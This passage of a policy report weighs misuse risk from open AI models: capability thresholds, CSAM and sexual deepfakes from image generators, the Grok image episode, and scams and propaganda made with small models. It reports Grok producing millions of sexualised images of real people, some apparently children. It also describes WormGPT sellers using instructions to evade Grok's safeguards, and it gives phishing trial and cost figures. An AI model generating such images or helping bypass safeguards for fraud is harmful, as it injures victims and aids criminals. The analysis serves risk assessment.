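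The random element matters especially for open models because an attacker needs only one that works. If ten developers each trained a model of the same size, and each had a 20% chance of producing one with a certain skill, the chance that at least one of the ten had it would be 89%. That is an upper estimate because developers copy one another's data and methods. The experiments also used tiny models and very simple skills, but this randomness is still a good reason to test the models in circulation rather than assume that every model of a given size has the same abilities.

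### What a smooth curve of ability implies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, plots their ability as a single score that rises fairly steadily over time. This seems to support the gradual view. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers the predecessor of the open model GLM-5.3, explains that the score comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers.

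CAISI treats the models as students. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Under this formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). A fixed gain in ability therefore multiplies the odds on every task by the same factor. On CAISI's charts, 400 points mean ten times the odds. Take a task that a model completes 1% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 99. Each further 400 points changes its success rate as follows:

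1% → 9% → 50% → 91% → 99%

Ability rises in a straight line here, while success on the task stays low, climbs quickly and then levels off. Success on a particular task can therefore change fairly quickly even if the curve on CAISI's chart is smooth.

The formula also helps to show how suddenly success arrives on a long task. If a task has 32 equally hard, independent stages and each follows CAISI's formula, raising the chance of finishing from 10% to 80% requires success at each stage to rise from 93.1% to 99.3%, a gain of about 410 points. A single-stage task needs about 620 points for the same improvement, so having 32 stages reduces the required gain by about a third. The stages have a larger effect on when success arrives, since a model needs around 660 points more for an even chance at the whole task than for an even chance at one stage. The multi-stage argument is right that success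 arrives late and then comes faster than expected, but on this scale the rise is still gradual.

However, the smoothness is partly an assumption. CAISI's formula gives every task a curve of the same steepness, so it can't represent a task on which success jumps. A comment on *A benchmark is a sensor*, another LessWrong post, describes a common alternative that also estimates how sharply each task separates weaker from stronger models. CAISI says it chose its version because it is simple and predicts results well. It fitted the overall scores to results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. Tests like these cover only some of what an attacker does.

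The choice of scale also matters. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a similar index and warns that a straight line on it does not mean other things are rising in a straight line. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the steady rise in Epoch's index and the exponential rise in METR's task lengths show the same trend on different scales, and that neither scale truly measures capability. CAISI's curve therefore doesn't show whether equal gains in ability add equal amounts of harm or whether most of the harm comes from the last few points.

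### Many attackers, many thresholds

Even if each attacker faced a sharp threshold, total risk could rise gradually because attackers differ in skill. Suppose 1,000 people want to commit the same crime, and each needs a model with a certain minimum score on the invented scale from the previous section.

| Model's score | People it is good enough for | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
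| 45 | 20 | |
| 60 | 200 | 180 |
| 75 | 650 | 450 |
| 90 | 950 | 300 |

Each person becomes able to carry out a misuse at a single capability level, but the number of people who can do so rises across the whole scale. The previous section placed a substitute model at 60 and a defended model at 75. Here, 200 people can already succeed with the substitute, so safeguards on the defended model barely affect them. Another 450 can succeed only with the defended model and would need to get past its safeguards, and the remaining 350 can't succeed with either. One misuse can therefore include all three cases that the previous section treated separately, and the question of whether older models are "already enough" is about how many people can succeed with them.

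Statisticians know this effect from other fields, and it has already caused confusion about AI. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute of a task. If so, tasks completed 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those completed half the time, but METR's figures show a larger gap. Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao shows that the same data could come from tasks that each have a constant risk, provided that some tasks are riskier than others. A gradual overall curve can be a mixture of much steeper ones, and we can't tell from the overall curve alone whether it is. This also applies to AISI's success rates, which are averages over many tasks.

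The population argument is strongest for crimes that attract many people with varied skills, such as scams. It is weaker when most would-be attackers lack the same thing. If 600 of the 1,000 people are stuck at the same difficult stage, a model that gets them past it adds 600 attackers at once. The argument is also weaker for crimes that very few people want to commit. With only five potential attackers, the risk jumps each time one of them becomes able to carry out the crime, even if an outsider who doesn't know their skills would estimate a smooth rise in expected harm. Biological attacks could have both features, though it is very hard to find out how skilled the would-be attackers are.

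### Safety levels as lines on a slope

AI developers nonetheless write their safety policies around discrete levels. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* says such thresholds are meant to define "a measurable point at which specific dangerous scenarios become possible," which describes a step. In biology, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that many developers have converged on "non-expert uplift", the point at which a model would help someone without specialist training to make a biological weapon.

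Anthropic calls its version of this threshold AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes it as covering models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use weapons such as pandemic pathogens. This wording specifies a misuse and a kind of attacker, but it uses "significantly help" instead of a success rate. Two careful evaluators could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

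Anthropic faced this kind of difficulty in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a "precautionary and provisional" step, without being sure that the model had reached the threshold. The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* reports that Anthropic now expects developers to spend significant time in a "zone of ambiguity". The post proposes keeping the existing red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes the obstacles attackers face. If risk rises gradually, such a zone is to be expected. Better tests would narrow it but not eliminate it, because there would be no natural boundary to find.

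A fixed threshold can still be useful when risk rises gradually. A speed limit, for example, tells drivers when to slow down and makes it harder to argue for an exception, even though the danger does not begin exactly at that speed. A developer can likewise commit in advance to stronger safeguards at a certain test score. GovAI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes a more direct alternative, limiting the risk itself. For example, a developer might require that a model raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. This suits a gradual rise better because it specifies how much added risk is too much, but such a probability is much harder to estimate than a test score. For that practical reason, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) prefers capability thresholds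 for now, while accepting that they may miss how people will actually use a model.

A model below a capability threshold isn't necessarily harmless. This matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer that underestimates how many attackers an open model will help can't withdraw weights it has already released.

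## Image generators: abuse with models released since 2022

Fake sexual images of real people are the clearest example of a misuse that open models have long been capable of. Anyone could download a capable image generator from 2022 onward, and by autumn 2023 offenders were sharing AI-made child abuse images so realistic that British law treats them like photographs. Even here, where the argument that an older open model is enough for misuse is strongest, a careless hosted tool clearly still did harm more than three years after open alternatives appeared. In January 2026, people used Grok, a hosted chatbot, to make sexualised images of women and children in numbers far beyond any known collection of such fakes.

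### Why the threshold is low

Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was the first open-weight image generator to reach a mass audience. It is a diffusion model, which means it was trained to remove random noise that software had added to captioned pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, leaving a picture that matches the user's caption. The early versions had about a billion parameters, less than a two-thousandth of Kimi K3's total, so they could run on a home computer with a good graphics card.

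This misuse needs only one plausible picture of a person, whereas a computer break-in may need dozens of stages to go right. Failed attempts cost almost nothing and nobody notices them, and choosing the best picture takes no expertise.

An image can harm the person it depicts even when viewers know that AI made it. Grok posted its images from its own account on X (formerly Twitter), so users could see that a chatbot had made them, and the women in them still demanded their removal.

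A general model's training data usually doesn't include a private individual's face, but fine-tuning can enable the model to generate it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes how the process came to need so little computing power that consumer computers could do it. Fine-tuning usually produces a small add-on to the original model, and people share these add-ons online as "variants". People made sexual fakes with Photoshop before AI image generators existed, but the generators let someone with no editing skill make many of them quickly.

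### The LAION-5B audit

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than 5 billion captioned images. The dataset is a list of links to pictures elsewhere on the web, according to Gizmodo. In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse online, began checking the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Fortune (2023) reports that someone in the field had tipped him off after another researcher noticed worrying keywords in the captions.

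Thiel used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that recognises pictures similar to ones already on file. He found more than 3,000 suspected items, of which at least 1,008 were confirmed, according to The Decoder. The confirmed items make up about one in 5 million entries, but this is a minimum because PhotoDNA works best on images that child-protection organisations already know. Stanford scanned only this dataset, so others may have the same problem.

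Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes the models as "trained directly on CSAM". Including this material was a serious failure by the people who assembled the data, and it harms the children in the pictures again. But it probably doesn't explain most of the models' ability to produce such imagery. Image generators can combine things they learned from separate pictures, so a model trained on a dataset with no illegal images might still be able to produce them.

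The audit called for anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them, and for an end to the distribution of generators based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline and published a cleaned version in 2024 with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). The cleaned version helps developers who train new models on it, but it does not change the models already in circulation, which run without the dataset.

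Fortune (2023) reports that Google trained its Imagen model on a LAION dataset but decided in 2022 not to release it, after an internal audit found pornography and racist slurs. OpenAI said it did not use any LAION data.

### Why users stayed with an older version

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, filtered sexual content out of the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022. According to Stanford's audit, this made that version safer. Many users disliked it because the filter had also removed a lot of harmless pictures of people, which made the model worse at drawing people. Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1 about two weeks later.

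Version 1.5 remained popular mostly because it ran on modest hardware and users had already built a lot of software and add-ons for it, many of which did not work with its successor. For anyone who wanted abusive images, the lack of filtering was another reason to keep using it. Filtering can make a new model safer, but people can keep using the unfiltered one as long as it is free to download.

In August 2024 Runway, which had published version 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face, but other people had copies and uploaded them again. A few months later, Hawkins and colleagues found that the base model still had over 3 million downloads a month on the site, nearly three times as many as Flux.1-Dev, a much newer model. Download counts exaggerate the number of users, since automated systems often fetch the same files repeatedly, and most of the use was presumably harmless. Even so, withdrawing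 the model from its main host did almost nothing to reduce access to it. The model was already two years old when Runway deleted it, and an earlier withdrawal might have reduced access more.

### Ready-made models of real people

Many people who want a fake image of a particular person don't need to fine-tune a model, because someone else has already shared a suitable variant. To study this, Hawkins and colleagues counted the variants that users had labelled "celebrity" on a large site for sharing image models, examined variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux there and on Hugging Face, and compared both sites' rules with what the sites hosted. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any images.

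They found 34,439 "celebrity" variants on the first site, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. The label was misleading, because more than 1,000 of these variants were tagged as depicting people from Instagram, one of whom had fewer than 10,000 followers. In the second part, they manually labelled 15,349 variants and found that 2,083 were made to depict an identifiable person. Of those, 96% depicted women.

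These numbers show how easy it was to find such models, not how much people abused them. Users may have made harmless pictures with many of the variants. Only 14.5% of the "celebrity" variants carried the tag "sexy", and far fewer carried explicit tags. But the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to be discreet, and the count leaves out anything people shared privately.

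A new open model may increase the supply of deepfakes even long after an older one has made them possible. Uploads of "celebrity" variants appeared to jump in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight generator with better picture quality. Hawkins and colleagues identified 1,271 Flux variants targeting real people within five months, compared with 810 for Stable Diffusion since 2022. The comparison is rough because they searched for the base model's name in each variant's title, and people may not have bothered to mention Stable Diffusion when nearly everyone used it.

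### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The best long-running figures on child abuse imagery come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed. Its first study of AI covered one month in 2023 on a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*. The IWF selected 11,108 of these as potentially criminal, and 12 analysts spent 87.5 hours assessing them.

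In *‘Worst nightmares’ come true*, Internet Watch Foundation analysts judged 2,978 AI-generated images illegal under UK law, 2,562 of which were realistic enough for the law to treat them like real abuse images. This is the strongest evidence that open models had passed the threshold by 2023, although the published counts don't identify which generator made each image. The foundation's *More AI-generated child sex abuse material is being posted online* (2024) reports that a repeat study in spring 2024 found 3,512 illegal images and videos in 30 days.

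The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) also publishes annual totals from its ordinary work. In the table, the 2023 figures come from the IWF, the 2024 and 2025 figures from its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, and the 2026 figure from Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The still-image counts for 2024 and 2025 are the totals minus the videos.

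| Period | Reports with realistic AI imagery | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | not given | not given |
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | about 4,600 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | not given | 6,310 | not given |

The total number of images and videos rose by only 14% in 2025, because still images fell by about a third while videos went from almost none to more than 3,000. IWF analysts think some offenders moved from stills to video. In the first half of 2026, there were about 40% more still images than in the whole of 2025, though the number had not passed the 2024 total.

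These figures are a poor measure of how much material exists because, as the IWF acknowledges, they depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Analysts may also fail to recognise some images as AI-made. Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that they often know an image is synthetic only because they know the real victim it depicts. AI material is still a small share of what they find. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery in 2025, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026), and the 491 reports with realistic AI imagery were under 0.2% of that total.

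The IWF has also observed that some offenders spend months mastering complicated software and use powerful hardware and the newest models, while others use all-in-one applications that require no technical knowledge. Safeguards on hosted models can do little to stop the first group, which has the skill and patience to work with open models. The second group depends on somebody offering a convenient service.

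### What Grok added

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X. In late December 2025, users found they could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to undress the person or put them in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

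The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reached a higher figure with a different method. It took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from an 11-day period and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 were sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Scaled up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period, this comes to about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Because the estimate for children is based on so few cases, sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for mistakes about age.

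The two totals differ partly because CCDH included men and children. Both also cover more than illegal imagery. CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily notes that CCDH did not say how many images were made without consent. Its figure of 23,000 images of children in 11 days is therefore not a count of CSAM and can't be compared directly with the IWF's 8,029 criminal images and videos for 2025. Some of Grok's output was nonetheless plainly abusive. Indicator reports that the IWF found people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

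Open models and "nudifying" apps had been able to produce such pictures for years, but Grok removed almost all of the effort. A user didn't have to find a model, install anything or even leave the conversation. Grok also published the result where the victim and her followers would see it, which a model on a home computer cannot do. Conger and colleagues compare its output of 1.8 million images in nine days with one of the largest forums for fakes of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose because the forum's material was video and generally more explicit, but Grok's output was far larger.

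The attacker's skill therefore matters less here than their willingness to make an effort. Many people who would never install an image generator will type a one-sentence prompt as a joke or to humiliate someone. An open model that takes an afternoon to set up can do everything they want, but it is not a realistic substitute for them. Premise 3, that attackers can find and run the substitute, is true of determined offenders but not of casual ones, who appear to have been numerous.

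The effect of later restrictions on Grok supports this. On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to users who pay for certain features, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X blocked requests to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, so some users may have continued there in private, and others may have moved to different tools. Nobody has measured how many did, and interest would probably have faded somewhat anyway. But even weak safeguards reduced the public abuse, although free open models remained available throughout.

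Safeguards on a hosted tool can be worth having even when a capable open model has existed for years, and they don't need to be strong enough to stop an expert. Grok's safeguards were too weak to stop even users who made no effort to get around them.

### Whether video is a new threshold

The 2022 image generators could not make convincing video, so their existence doesn't show what people can do with AI video. The Internet Watch Foundation saw the first convincing AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2024. Its *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’* describes these as only partly synthetic, because offenders had put another person's face onto real, existing footage.

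Developers released several open-weight video models in 2025, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) says they became popular with offenders immediately. Offenders made the new videos from written prompts and still pictures instead of existing footage. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the IWF found 1,286 AI videos in the first half of that year, compared with two in the same period of 2024. Over the year, the videos grew from simple clips into longer films with several characters and, more recently, sound.

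Video looks like a real second threshold, which open models were too weak to meet until 2025. More searching by analysts, once they knew such videos existed, is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 to 3,443. The IWF also placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 33% of the AI-generated images. Premise 4, that ability above the threshold adds little harm, is therefore false for child abuse imagery, at least for the step from still images to video.

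Video also shows that closed models can be the only ones with a capability for a time, even in a field where open models started early. OpenAI demonstrated Sora, its closed video generator, in February 2024, so this period lasted about a year. During that time, a developer of an open video model could still have prevented some harm by filtering its training data or delaying release. It is now too late to do this for short clips, but it may still be possible for longer and more controllable video, which offenders can produce with today's open models only with considerable work.

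### What can still reduce the harm

Nobody can recall the models that people already have, but sites can make abusive variants harder to find. Hugging Face's policy prohibited publishing content without the consent of the people it represents, yet Hawkins and colleagues found 197 variants depicting real people there. The larger image-model site prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages but not the models for making them. Its enforcement worked much better against CSAM, which it took seriously. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variants there designed to depict minors realistically.

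*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) records that one site went further in 2025 and banned content based on real people's likenesses. Newcomers then have to search harder, and the Grok case suggests that small obstacles deter many people. Action against a few prolific users could also help, since one account had uploaded 975 of the "celebrity" variants in the Oxford study.

Criminal law applies even to people who use open models privately, although police first have to find them. The UK has made it illegal to adapt an AI model to create child abuse imagery or to distribute such a model, with a prison sentence of up to five years for developing one. Police can therefore act on the model itself without having to prove who made a particular picture. The IWF says AI-generated child abuse imagery is legal in some EU member states, and it is campaigning for a directive that would change this.

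Legal duties to remove abusive images apply whichever model made the image, so they remain useful however many open models exist. They also address the part of the harm caused by other people seeing the image. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and take it down quickly once they know about it. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that the British regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

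Enforcement has been slow compared with the abuse. Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026, after the worst of the abuse had passed, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it in October. X was also slow to remove the pictures. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January, and that pictures from deleted posts could still be reached at their direct URLs.

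Children can also report images of themselves through Report Remove, a British service that blocks the images from appearing online. It received 420 reports of apparently faked or manipulated images in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these may not have involved AI. Because the service blocks the images themselves, it can help a child whether the picture came from Grok, a nudifying app or a copy of Stable Diffusion from 2022.

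## Spam, scams and influence operations with small language models

Small open models can already write most of the text that spammers, fraudsters and propagandists use. A scam email only has to read naturally and suit the person who receives it, and models that fit on a home computer have been able to write such emails since about 2023. The harder parts are getting the message delivered, finding people who will respond and collecting the money, and a better model helps little with these. Stronger models do seem to help in live conversation, where the best hosted ones are now more persuasive than trained humans.

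### What a single message needs

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested how much a language model's size affects how persuasive a single short message is. They had 24 models write 720 messages, each arguing for a position on one of ten US political issues. A sample of 25,982 American adults read a message from a model, a message from a person or nothing, then said how much they agreed with the position. A message from a model of average size in the study, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinions by 5.8 percentage points.

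Two small open models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, did about as well as the human writers and as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were then among the strongest hosted models. At 4 bits per parameter, Llama-2-13B takes up roughly 6.5 gigabytes, so it fits easily on a good home graphics card.

"About as well" means only that the experiment found no clear difference between these particular models. Across all 24 models, persuasion rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of size, so a model ten times larger gained:

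1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9 points

By the same formula, a 7-billion-parameter model would trail a 300-billion-parameter model by nearly 5 points. Small models may therefore be somewhat weaker on average, even if the best of them are hard to tell apart from frontier models.

Larger models probably persuade better because they more reliably complete the basic task, which suggests that the benefit of size soon runs out. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message up to three points for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged two points or fewer persuaded nobody, while persuasion climbed steeply between 2.5 and 3. After the researchers controlled for this score, neither model size nor moral or emotional language made a clear difference. They had not planned this analysis, which makes it weaker evidence. If it is right, a single message has to meet only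 a low standard to persuade, and the strongest models already score all three points.

### WormGPT and CopyCop

Criminals began paying for open models early. WormGPT, a chatbot that would not refuse requests, appeared on an underground forum in June 2023. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* traces it to an open model from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The model was reportedly GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model released in 2021. Access cost €60 to €100 a month, according to Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025). A journalist soon identified the creator, who closed the service that summer and, according to Unit 42, blamed the bad publicity.

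Other sellers kept using the WormGPT name. The Decoder's *Cybercriminals are upgrading WormGPT with new AI models* describes two versions that the security company Cato Networks found in 2025. One sent its customers' requests to Grok through xAI's API and used instructions to get around Grok's safeguards. The other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Vitaly Simonovich of Cato told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise the first tool's instructions and cut off its access. Mistral has no similar way to stop the second.

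*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites an analysis of 212 cases that identified eight models behind criminal services selling phishing emails, among other things. Some of the services used uncensored open models. Their customers were probably paying for convenience, since there are many free alternatives. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj found that more than half of the modified models he tracked came in a format designed for consumer hardware. Sales figures show demand for these tools, but not how well the emails worked.

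Propagandists have also moved to small open models. CopyCop is a network of fake news websites that John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, very likely runs with support from Russian military intelligence. In 2024 it used AI to translate and rewrite articles from real news outlets, and published over 19,000 a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, presents evidence that the network was running its own models instead of relying on Western AI companies. It identifies two uncensored versions of Llama 3 8B as the likely ones. Meta had released the original more than a year earlier. CopyCop seems to have settled for a model that runs on a home computer, even though its state sponsor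 reportedly helped pay for its computing.

CopyCop's writing didn't have to be good. One supposed exclusive it published, about Russian plans for a retaliatory attack, ended with the model's note that its rewrite was meant to be clear and concise.

CopyCop published many new AI-written articles, but Recorded Future (2024) found that they had received little or no amplification on social media by early June of that year. The material that does spread, including deepfakes, long dossiers and fake interviews with supposed whistleblowers, spreads because pro-Russian influencers promote it. The rewritten news articles seem mainly to fill the websites until their operators need the sites to publish one of these stories. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans in 2025, only six had carried original CopyCop content or received a mention on social media by the time Recorded Future reported on them.

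### Short conversations

A propagandist can also have a model talk to people instead of sending them finished text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effects of model size, further training and instructions separately.

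| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, apparently of the same size | 3.5 |
| Open Llama models with a second model choosing their replies | 2.3 |
| Open Llama models fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
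| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Model size matters here, but less than expected. GPT-4.5 took roughly 280 times as much training compute as Llama 3.1 8B. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, that would be worth about 4 points, and better training and a one-line instruction can make up much of the difference. Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an earlier study that found messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile significantly more persuasive.

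The most worrying result for open models came from adding a second model, called a reward model, which predicts how much each possible reply will change the other person's mind. At every turn, Llama 3.1 8B drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

An attacker could not simply download this system, however, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues had fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations whose effect on opinion they had measured. Someone who wanted to avoid hosted models would have to find comparable data and train an open reward model on it. Even with the reward model, the small Llama was less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinions by nearly 12 points without one.

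The participants were also paid volunteers. Most people who receive a political message from a stranger won't spend nine minutes discussing it, and Hackenburg and colleagues think this lack of attention may be the main limit on AI persuasion outside experiments.

### Phishing trials

Phishing emails try to get people to click a malicious link or give away information. Several teams have tested AI-written phishing emails on people. Fred Heiding, a security researcher, ran three such trials with different colleagues, and the AI's results improved sharply between the first two. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested emails on 112 people. Between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with 69% to 79% for emails people designed using an established set of rules.

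A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, found no gap. They divided 101 people, mostly students and others linked to universities, into four groups:

| Who wrote the email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
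| AI with a person checking and editing | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54% for AI alone represents 14 clicks. The emails also differed in personalization as well as authorship, because the AI system first searched the web for each recipient's work and interests, while the human experts wrote one email about a research project for their whole group. GPT-4o did most of the searching and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. The profiles built from these searches were accurate and useful for 88% of people. About 40% of those who got AI emails and answered the follow-up survey said the personal details made them trust the message.

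Personal details may therefore matter far more in phishing than in political argument. A reader can judge an argument about taxes without knowing who sent it, but an email from a stranger has to give some reason for writing. A small model could probably write the email once it had the profile, but it is much less clear that it could research the profile as reliably. The trial doesn't help answer this, because Heiding and colleagues tried the open Llama 3.1 but sent none of its emails.

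In the third trial, reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on at least one.

| Model | Emails sent | Emails that drew a click |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 |
| Grok | 83 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 |
| GPT | 33 | 0 |
| Claude | 22 | 1 |

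These results are not a sound basis for ranking the models. The test used only nine different emails, five of which drew clicks, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025), so one tempting offer could account for most of a model's score. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. No group received human-written scams, so the trial shows that AI-written emails can fool some older people, but not that they fool more of them than ordinary scams do.

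### The price of a million messages

Text from a small open model costs almost nothing. Assume that a hosting company charges $0.10 per million tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, and that each message takes 300 tokens of instructions and 130 tokens of output, or about 100 words. For a million messages:

1,000,000 × (300 + 130) = 430 million tokens

430 × $0.10 = $43

At ten times that price, the bill would still be $430. By the same calculation, CopyCop's 19,000 articles a month would cost around $3 if each took 1,600 tokens. Someone with a suitable graphics card could also write the million messages at home, where no company would see them. This would take about a day and a half at an assumed 1,000 output tokens per second.

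Sending spam emails costs far more than generating their text. Spam filters block web domains that send too many emails, so the sender has to keep buying new ones. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this costs about one cent per email, or $10,000 for a million, which is more than 200 times the cost of the text.

Next, suppose that one recipient in 1,000 clicks. Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a figure they borrow from legitimate online marketing, and that each successful scam brings in $136. The campaign would then earn:

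1,000 clicks × 2.35% × $136 ≈ $3,200

That is a loss of almost $7,000, and generating the text for free would reduce it by only $43. To make money, the fraudster would need a cheaper way to send emails, a better list of targets or more victims who pay.

The researched, personal emails in the 2024 trial, by contrast, would each bring in about $1.73 on the same assumptions if 54% of recipients clicked. Running the hosted models cost about 4 cents per email, so a free model that drew even 3% fewer clicks would lose the fraudster more money than it saved. The true income is probably much lower, since the estimate leaves out the work of turning a click into money. Even so, price is a weak reason to use a small model for targeted phishing. A stronger reason is that a small open model has no working safeguards and no company monitoring its use.

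Models do help with some of the other obstacles. Heiding and Lermen point out that many filters look for text they have seen in earlier scams, which works poorly when every email is different. Models also let fraudsters write fluently in languages they don't speak. CopyCop started publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili in 2025. Small models can do some of this, although they tend to write less well in less common languages.

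Accounts and payments are harder to automate. CopyCop's operators used at least 43 throwaway email addresses to register websites aimed at France. In fraud, the payment often fails even when the message has worked. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the California trial said he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. The bank's check would have worked just as well whether a person or any model had written the email. The same is true of identity checks for people who register web domains and a reliable way for recipients to verify who sent a message, both of which Heiding and Lermen recommend.

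### Where stronger models may still matter

The best hosted models are now more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

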